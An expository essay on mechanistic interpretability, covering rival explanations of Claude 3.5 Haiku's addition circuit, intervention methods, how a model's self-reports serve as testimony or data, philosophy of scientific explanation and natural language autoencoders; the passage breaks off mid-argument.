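# Testing rival mechanistic explanations of AI models by predicting what the models report about themselves

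## Mechanistic explanations, interventions and a model's reports about itself

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the computations inside a neural network to explain what the network does. A mechanistic explanation specifies the algorithm that produces a behaviour and which parts of the network carry out each step. Language models offer a second source of information, because anyone can ask a model how it reached an answer. The model's reply, called a self-report, can conflict with what researchers find inside the model.

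*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The paper reports routes that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. Another works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. The companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes a further route that also tracks size, with intermediate precision.

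Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the traced circuit doesn't use it. The researchers repeated the tracing inside this conversation, in case the model had switched methods, and found the same set of features behind the answer.

### The parts of a model

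A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, treats "347" as a single token, so it can produce a three-digit answer in one step. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. In a standard layer, the stream after the layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the attention heads and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention heads move information between positions, so facts about 36 and 59 can reach the equals sign. An MLP is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information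 at one position. Since every component adds to the same stream, researchers can split the final result into contributions from individual components.

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activation that track one concept and affect the model's behaviour. "Ends in 6" is a feature in the addition example. Lindsey and colleagues obtained their features by training a replacement model, a second network whose 30 million features imitate Haiku's MLP layers. A circuit is a subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers think produce one behaviour.

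Ameisen and colleagues point out that the network needs an intermediate stage of lookup-table features, such as one that responds to 6 + 9, because no single step can lead from two digits to "the sum is 5". This follows from algebra. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the amount by which that sum exceeds the threshold when the inputs are *a* and *b*. Because the sum is linear, *f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4). If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

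The replacement model copies Haiku imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the circuits they derive from it as hypotheses about Haiku itself. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Interventions

Researchers test a hypothesis of this kind by intervening on the model, deliberately changing activations or components and observing the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect this practice to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed.

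- Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers save the activations from "The capital of France is", run the model on "The capital of Germany is", and insert one saved activation into the second run. If the model now answers Paris, that component carries information that matters to the answer.
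- Steering strengthens, weakens or adds a pattern of activation in order to push the output in a chosen direction.

Causal scrubbing is a more demanding relative of patching that replaces every activation a hypothesis calls interchangeable.

Ameisen and colleagues set each group of addition features to the negative of its normal value. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the whole last-digit route weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91.

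These numbers are weaker evidence against the carrying story than they look. In the school method the tens digit depends on the ones digits through the carry, whereas in the traced circuit it comes from the size estimate. The two accounts disagree about the answer only when an intervention leaves nothing to carry. Suppose someone replaced the lookup features for 6 + 9 with features for 1 + 2. A model that carries would answer 83, while one with separate routes would answer 93, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 3. The observed 98 does not distinguish the two accounts, because a model that carries would add 9 + 9 to get 18, write 8, carry 1 and also reach 98. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would have led one to expect 92 rather than the observed 91, and they advise against relying on such numerology.

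A more informative result came when they steered against the lookup features for 6 + 9, and the model's answers spread over a range of 5. That is consistent with a model that had lost its last-digit route but kept a fair estimate of the sum's size. If the model had lost its ones column instead, it would have had no basis for any last digit and could not have told whether the tens digit was 8 or 9, so one would expect its answers to scatter anywhere from 80 to 99.

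Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup features active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. Swapping the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the features set the last digit, even in a text that contains no explicit sum. The swap doesn't test the carrying account, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

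### What the model would say

So far the two accounts concern only the sum. To predict the explanation the model gives afterwards, each needs a further assumption about where explanations come from.

Suppose first that the model did carry, and that its explanation was based on the steps it took. Intervening on the ones step should then change its report of that step. If the intervention replaces 6 + 9 with 9 + 9, the model should report a ones sum of 18.

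Lindsey and colleagues propose instead that Haiku learned to add as training adjusted its internal circuits, and learned to explain addition separately, by imitating explanations in its training text. If they are right, the model should describe the school method whether or not anyone disturbs the last-digit route, and it should not mention an estimate near 92. It might reconstruct the working from whatever answer it has just given, adjusting the digits to fit.

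In an ordinary run, both accounts predict the same sentence about carrying the 1. Their predictions differ once someone alters the model's internals and asks the question again. Ameisen and colleagues measured features and answers in their interventions, and the altered model's explanation would be a further measurement.

### Three kinds of self-report

A model can report on different things, and the evidence needed to check it varies accordingly.

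- Reports about behaviour concern what a model does or would do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on attributes such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They then asked the models to state the weights and compared the statements with the weights that the models' choices implied. A check of this sort needs no access to the internals.
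- Reports about reasons concern how a model arrived at a particular answer. "I carried the 1" belongs here. The answer itself cannot confirm or refute such a report, since many procedures lead to 95, and a check requires some knowledge of the circuit.
- Reports about internal states concern what is going on in the model at the time. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection, which adds a vector standing for a concept to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Here the experimenter knows the right answer because the experimenter put the state there.

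With the last kind, asking the question can change the state being reported. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined numerical ratings that models give of their own emotion-like states. Steering the model along the corresponding directions shifted the ratings as expected, which suggests a causal link between state and report. But asking for a rating also changed the state. The paper concludes that nobody should use such a rating as a measurement without first showing that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

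### Testimony and datum

A listener can also treat a self-report as either testimony or a datum. Treating it as testimony means believing what it says, at least provisionally. Someone who treats it as a datum accepts only that the model produced those words under those conditions, and expects an explanation of the model to predict that. Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 is misleading as testimony but sound as a datum, because Haiku did produce it and a complete account of Haiku has to include the reason.

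The distinction comes from the psychology of human subjects. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed treating what people say while solving problems the same way as reaction times and eye movements. A theory of the person should generate the words, without assuming that they describe the person's thinking correctly. Their example is a subject who says that he used subgoals to solve a problem. That claim alone proves little, because it is easy to devise a model of a mind that would say so without consulting any memory of the solution. If the subject immediately names specific subgoals that are relevant and agree with other evidence of how he solved the problem, the report is much harder to explain without supposing that he remembers them.

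Haiku's explanation is also specific, listing each column and its total. But anyone who knows the school method could work out those details from 36 and 59 alone, so they are poor evidence that Haiku has access to its actual computation. They also conflict with the other evidence, which for a language model includes the traced circuit.

Ericsson and Simon argue that using reports as data requires a theory of how subjects produce them, just as weighing objects requires at least a rudimentary theory of the balance, and that researchers must develop and test the theory of reporting together with their theory of the task. The two accounts of addition needed this same extra assumption before they yielded any forecast about the explanation. If the forecast fails, the account of adding or the account of reporting may be wrong.

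Piccinini (2003), in *Data from Introspective Reports*, rejects both faith in introspective reports and general scepticism about them, observing that people in everyday life learn from what others say about their minds without blindly accepting it. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a language model's report as introspection only if the internal state is causally connected to the report's content. A true report can lack that connection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Such a report is accurate but lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the thing it describes. Grounding matters a great deal to someone who wants to rely on testimony, but a report can be useful data without it. Even a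 false report may help to choose between two explanations if only one of them predicted it.

### Underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but allows one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and so on. The answer 95 likewise rules out a model that adds badly but leaves open both carrying and separate routes. More sums of the same kind would not help, because both procedures get them right.

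Interventions add evidence, but a failed prediction rarely has only one possible explanation. The encyclopedia credits the physicist Pierre Duhem with observing that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with background assumptions, any of which may be wrong. When the model answers 91 where one might have expected 92, the account of separate routes may be wrong, but a defender could instead blame the label on a feature, the gap between Haiku and its replacement model, or the strength of the steering.

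A successful intervention also does not show that an explanation is the only one available. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that matter just as much to refusal may remain undiscovered. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, across a range of models, groups of MLP neurons each produce one digit position of an arithmetic answer, and that interventions on these groups change single output digits. The paper interprets this as a structured process that goes beyond heuristics, whereas Ameisen and colleagues relate their results to earlier work that describes addition as a collection of parallel heuristics. The two descriptions need not conflict, since different models may add in different ways, but either could be consistent with successful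 control of a digit.

When several incompatible explanations of a model pass the usual tests, should researchers judge them by how well they predict what the model does, and what it says about itself, after someone alters its internals? One view is that an explanation is as good as its predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) comes close to this when it reduces validation to whether a hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour well. Another view is that correct predictions are not enough, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) therefore offers five principles for inferring a mechanism from observations inside a model. A third view is that an explanation should also have to predict the model's reports about itself, whether or not they are true.

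## The view that an explanation is as good as its predictions

Replacing Haiku's features for 6 + 9 with those for 1 + 2 would test the two accounts of how it adds, because Haiku should answer 83 if it carries and 93 if it uses separate routes. People who judge explanations by their predictions would run this and similar experiments, then prefer the account that better predicted the answers. They don't think research has any other way to settle which account is really true.

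This view is attractive partly for practical reasons. A researcher who can predict the effect of a change inside a model can repair a fault, and one who can predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can warn people before it fails. Neither task depends on whether "ends in 6" is the correct name for a feature. Under this view, researchers who disagree about what features and circuits are can also compare their work by predicting the results of the same experiment.

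### Prediction and control in the philosophy of science

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning they describe observable things correctly. In his view, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, whatever it says about things nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes his view that explanation is a use people make of theories. On this account, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the context determines which alternatives matter.

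This fits the addition example well. The last-digit route explains why Haiku answered 95 rather than 94, while the estimate of the sum's size explains why it answered 95 rather than 85. A neural network is an odd case for van Fraassen, though, because researchers can read every activation, so very little is unobservable in the ordinary sense. They can't read off the role that an account gives to an activation, such as "this is the carried 1". Someone who followed van Fraassen could use such labels without believing in them, as long as the predictions were correct.

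The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limit on what could count as relevant. They argued that, on his account, the positions of the planets could explain the time of someone's death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science recognises no such influence, but that reply is weaker in interpretability, which has little settled theory.

On Woodward's account of causation, accurate prediction is not enough for explanation. An explanation of an outcome *E* gives a generalisation *E* = *f*(*C*) and the actual value of *C*, and it shows how *E* would have changed if an intervention had set *C* to another value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. "Men who take these pills don't become pregnant" predicts the outcome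 perfectly, but the pills don't explain it because he still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them. Changing whether he takes the pills would therefore reveal an error that prediction alone would miss.

On Woodward's account, explanations also hold over a limited range. Hooke's law correctly gives a spring's force until the spring stretches too far. Likewise, a claim about a feature may hold for some inputs and steering strengths but not others. A claim that holds over a wider range answers more questions. Woodward's theory is pragmatic only because it ties explanation to a useful goal. Unlike van Fraassen's, it doesn't make the quality of an explanation depend on what the audience wants to know.

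### What a predictive interpretation must specify

Both ideas appear in recent writing on interpretability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls an account of a model's internals a mechanistic explanation only if it makes correct predictions about new examples and researchers can test it by intervening, among other conditions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

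Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine output. It may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, which would mean the model shows no such bias. Both readings predict correctly on familiar data, so repeating the experiment there cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for a sentence that mentions a female doctor. Lee and colleagues conclude that only predictions about unfamiliar data can determine which reading to use when repairing the model.

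On this view, a predictive interpretation must state what should happen under counterfactual conditions, and under which assumptions. It must also specify a measurable quantity. For instance, a claim that a model's representations of gender and profession are "entangled" could refer to the angle between two subspaces, the number of dimensions the representations occupy or the distance between two distributions, and each meaning predicts different failures. The quantity must also distinguish between competing explanations. If two different changes in geometry would produce the same failure, observing that failure doesn't favour either.

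Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all of them:

- sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into features
- concept bottleneck models, which route their predictions through concepts that people have specified
- attention maps
- probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations

No family gets an unqualified yes for predictiveness. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, but they show how far current practice falls short of what this view requires.

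### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals can be used to predict how it will handle inputs unlike its training data. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every invalid one had neither property. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on these strings either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

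The models all did almost perfectly on familiar strings but split into groups on new ones. Some counted, some came close to the nesting rule, and a small group of one-layer models used only the first bracket.

Li and colleagues used a pattern of attention as their internal sign. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which never happens in a nested string. The researchers looked for such heads using only familiar strings, and predicted that models with at least one would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those flagged followed the rule on more than half of the new strings. The flagged models made up 68% of all the models that did so.

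The researchers repeated the exercise with 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit all the training sentences. Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of the 79 models followed the grammatical rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Checking the attention head was only a modest improvement on that.

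For the bracket models, Li and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a baseline that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small). They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast based on | Settings already seen | New combination of depth and weight decay |
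|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models was useful when the forecaster had not seen others trained in the same way, and unnecessary otherwise.

The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less. This happened in models whose heads attended to the offending positions in the new strings. But models with another type of head, whose focus depends on how the string ends, followed the rule more after ablation. In the question models, ablating the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

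Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist and accept a sign that forecasts behaviour, whether or not it causes the behaviour. Their results show that judging an explanation by its predictions requires specifying which predictions. The claim "Models with this head will follow the nesting rule" forecasts behaviour well, but "This head carries out the nesting rule" forecasts the wrong result of ablation for one type of head. A mechanistic explanation makes the second kind of claim, so its tests have to include interventions. The range of inputs also matters, because a mechanism that looks unimportant on familiar inputs may matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on new strings.

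### Testing components with planned interventions

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) present HYVE, an AI agent that explains circuits researchers have already located. Working on one component at a time, HYVE observes its activations, proposes what it does, and writes a plan that names the intervention, the expected result and the result that would refute the proposal. It then writes and runs the code. If the proposal is refuted, HYVE tries again, testing at most three hypotheses.

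The benchmark consists of 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting or sorting, with 163 components in all. Because the correct answers are known, Khan and colleagues could score the explanations directly. They ran HYVE with four language models, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at classifying components into five roles, with 79%. Always guessing the most common role would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at describing the whole circuit's task, with 83%. Free descriptions of single components were harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

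Without the interventions, the accuracy of the task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 point with the much weaker Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, and many good tests therefore produced no evidence.

A comparison with Claude Code, a general programming agent, shows why the choice of score matters. On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code described the circuit's overall purpose as accurately as HYVE did with the same underlying model. Yet it had intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it had worked out the task from examples without loading the network. An explainer can guess a circuit's purpose from its inputs and outputs, but it needs interventions to support its claims about individual components.

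Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a natural circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. When HYVE used Claude, human judges rated eight descriptions correct and two partly correct. When it used Gemini, which had given the best task descriptions on the benchmark, they rated one correct and seven wrong. These were often wrong because the agent had mistaken a signal that accompanies the answer for one that produces it.

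### How to score rival accounts

HYVE ends each test with a verdict of supported or refuted. A graded score is more informative, because rival explanations often predict an effect in the same direction but with different confidence. Predictive adequacy is how well an explanation predicts outcomes not used to build it, and it can be measured in four steps.

1. Fix the hypothesis. Researchers write down which parts carry out which steps, along with any assumptions about what an intervention does and how strong it should be.
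2. Derive a probability for each possible outcome of each planned intervention.
3. Run interventions whose results played no part in building any of the accounts.
4. Score each account by the probability it gave to what happened, and compare it with baselines that see only the input.

In an invented example, a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", and researchers plan three interventions. Accounts A and B describe different circuits, so they give different probabilities.

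| Intervention | Probability of "yes" under A | Probability of "yes" under B | Outcome | Ratio in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |

Account A gave the observed sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and account B gave it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 in favour of A. Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely should now give A a probability of 80%, while someone who began at 4 to 1 against A should now think them equally likely.

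The ratio of 4 comes entirely from the third intervention, the only one on which the accounts disagree. More results like the first two would raise confidence in both accounts relative to a poor baseline, but would not change the ratio. To choose between accounts, researchers should therefore look for interventions where the forecasts differ most. They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the outcomes are independent under each account, which is doubtful if the three interventions are slight variations on one ablation.

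A baseline that uses only the input must give the same forecast whichever part of the model someone has altered. Suppose the model normally answers "yes" to this question 90% of the time and the baseline forecasts 0.9 throughout. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Account A gives the sequence eight times that probability, and account B gives it twice that probability even though B predicted the wrong answer on the only informative test. A stronger baseline might use the fact that interventions of this general type leave "yes" in place two times out of three. It would score 0.148, only slightly below B's 0.162. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's persistent problems.

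When the outcome is the size of an effect, the same survey suggests measuring the average gap between predicted and observed effects, or the correlation between them. The gap is the stricter test, because an explanation that predicts every effect at half its true size would still correlate perfectly with the observed effects.

The choice of interventions can also bias the result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state in advance the distributions from which they draw inputs and interventions, so that a score estimates a defined quantity. The method then gives confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers watch the results as they arrive or focus on cases where they suspect the explanation will fail. This matters here because a search for disagreements between accounts is adaptive in the same way.

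### Why predictions made in advance count for more

Suppose someone looks at the three outcomes in the invented example and then proposes account C, which gives "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. C gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.97, higher than A does. But C's good fit was guaranteed, unlike the success of A's forecast, because C's author could have written a matching account for any of the eight possible patterns of outcomes.

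Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that a lucky guess is no better supported for having been made before the evidence was known. He thought predictive theories seem stronger because their proposers usually have other grounds for them.

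An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher supports Whewell's side. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, then predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but most people would trust the second person far more, because predicting 99 tosses correctly suggests a reliable method.

Colin Howson offered an opposing case. Someone draws tickets many times from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the proportion of black tickets in the urn from the proportion among the draws. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the same data support it well. Using the data twice is harmless here because the background theory leaves only one number to estimate.

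Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer an explanation that fits both examples. Someone who adjusts a theory to fit data may overfit, matching the accidents of that sample along with the real pattern, and the theory will then do badly on new data. They suggest that fitting a theory afterwards is a fault only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. Keeping a circuit fixed and estimating how strongly one feature pushes the answer is close to Howson's urn example. A researcher has far more freedom to overfit when relabeling features, changing the steering strength and adding backup components until the circuit yields 91 instead of 92.

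On this reasoning, whether a result influenced the account matters more than its date. An intervention from last year is still a fair test if the people who built the account did not use it. Alan Musgrave also brought in rival theories, counting a prediction as novel if the best competing theory doesn't also make it. In the invented example, only the third intervention meets that condition.

### The black-box objection

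If explanations are judged only by their forecasts, an opaque predictor could be rated best. A second network trained to forecast the model's answers might outscore every circuit account while explaining nothing. Something close to this happened to Li and colleagues, whose baseline reached 0.95 using only facts about how each model was built and trained.

The usual reply is that the predictions must be about changes to the parts the explanation names. A predictor given only the input makes the same prediction whether the last-digit route or the size estimate is ablated, so it can't show what would have happened if either part had been different, as Woodward requires of an explanation. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant for the same reason, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

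This reply excludes predictors that see only inputs, but someone could also tell a predictor which part has changed. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a system that alters its own components, records the effects and learns to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried. Its average error on those was 0.0138, compared with 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled the effects among the interventions. In a related experiment, increasing the number of practice interventions on pairs of components from 4 to 56 reduced the error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. A predictor can therefore make good forecasts about named parts without anyone having described an algorithm.

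A defender of the predictive view could accept such a system as a partial explanation. It learned which components were redundant and which could replace others, but did not reliably learn which ones worked only in combination. A better response is to require predictions about unfamiliar kinds of intervention. A predictor that has learned the effects of disabling components has no obvious way to predict the effect of replacing 6 + 9 with 1 + 2. The account of separate routes predicts the answer 93 before anyone has tried a similar swap. By this standard, an explanation is better if it applies well beyond the experiments it was based on, which is close to what Woodward means by holding over a wide range.

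An exact copy of the model is harder to exclude. Researchers could apply any intervention to the copy first and forecast the original's response perfectly, even for untried kinds of intervention, but they would only be running the experiment twice. To rule this out, a defender of this view has to require that the forecast follow from a description of the steps that people can work through. Barez and colleagues propose measuring part of this by comparing how accurately people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. This keeps prediction as the test but adds a condition about human understanding, so accurate forecasts alone no longer make an explanation good.

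## The view that correct predictions are not enough

A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Both result from a drop in air pressure, so pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. For that reason, the barometer reading doesn't count as a cause of the storm under Woodward's account of causation. Other philosophers also require an explanation to describe how the cause produces the effect. Someone who knows that low pressure brings storms can forecast them and work out what would happen if the pressure rose, but still doesn't know how a storm forms. To explain that, they would have to describe how air flows into the low-pressure area, rises, and cools until its moisture condenses.

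### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave this demand its best-known form in 2000. They held that scientists explain something by describing its mechanism, which they defined as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this tradition to interpretability researchers and repeat its contrast between mechanistic models and descriptive ones, which fit a system's behaviour without capturing its causal structure.

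Craver's main example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predicted its shape and speed, but they didn't know what in the cell membrane let the charged particles through. Biologists later found the channels that the particles pass through. Craver argues that the equations alone did not explain how the membrane changes.

Craver also proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. The lookup features for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku pass, since suppressing them disturbs the answer and they stay inactive when the model computes a different sum. A barometer passes only half the test, because its needle responds to storms but moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

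Suppose someone wrote a program that forecasts Haiku's answers to addition problems by carrying the 1 and then applying corrections fitted to every intervention tried so far. If the traced circuit is right, Haiku doesn't carry, so the program is a bad explanation even when all its forecasts are correct. Someone using it to repair an error in Haiku's addition would look for a step that isn't there.

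### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues apply a similar standard to current interpretability research. They argue that researchers often show one thing about a component and then claim another. They break the inference from observation to mechanism into five questions.

1. Which object explains the behaviour: a neuron, a feature, a circuit, or a pattern across many units?
2. Does the model use the information in that object, or is the information merely present?
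3. What does the component do with it?
4. How do the components' roles depend on each other?
5. What stays the same when the training run, the task or the size of the model changes?

The answers also depend on the measurement method. Results from activation patching, for instance, can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output.

Predictions about ablation most easily mislead on the third question. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a song region in the brains of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing, which suggests that the region produces the song. But birds that lose the region permanently later recover their singing. The sudden silencing had disrupted singing by disturbing other circuits downstream. Language models can show the opposite problem, because later components partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads. In both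 cases, the intervention shows that a component matters but not what it does.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor region on both sides of its brain become active. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues needed both experiments to conclude that the two sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

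A network may have more than one correct list of parts. Williams and colleagues point out that a neuron firing can be a single step in one explanation and a mechanism of opening and closing channels in another. They criticise interpretability researchers for seeking the "true" features of a network. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split activations into coarser or finer features depending on the researcher's settings, which is a problem only for someone who assumes that one division must be right. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their position therefore gives uncertain support to anyone who wants to rank real parts above good predictions. However, a mechanist can accept several levels of description and still insist that a description at any level can be false.

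### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are a useful test of this view because their output reads like an explanation, but their training rewards something else. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

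- The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text. Researchers take one activation from the residual stream and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets about it.
- The activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It sees only the text, and a final linear step converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

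Let *h* be the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. Training reduces ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when the distance is smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

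Here *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This initial training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its starting style. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, nevertheless counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

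### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this criterion tests only whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine a text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" helps the reconstructor identify the activation. The part about softening bad news describes the activation's role, and deleting it might not change the reconstruction. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

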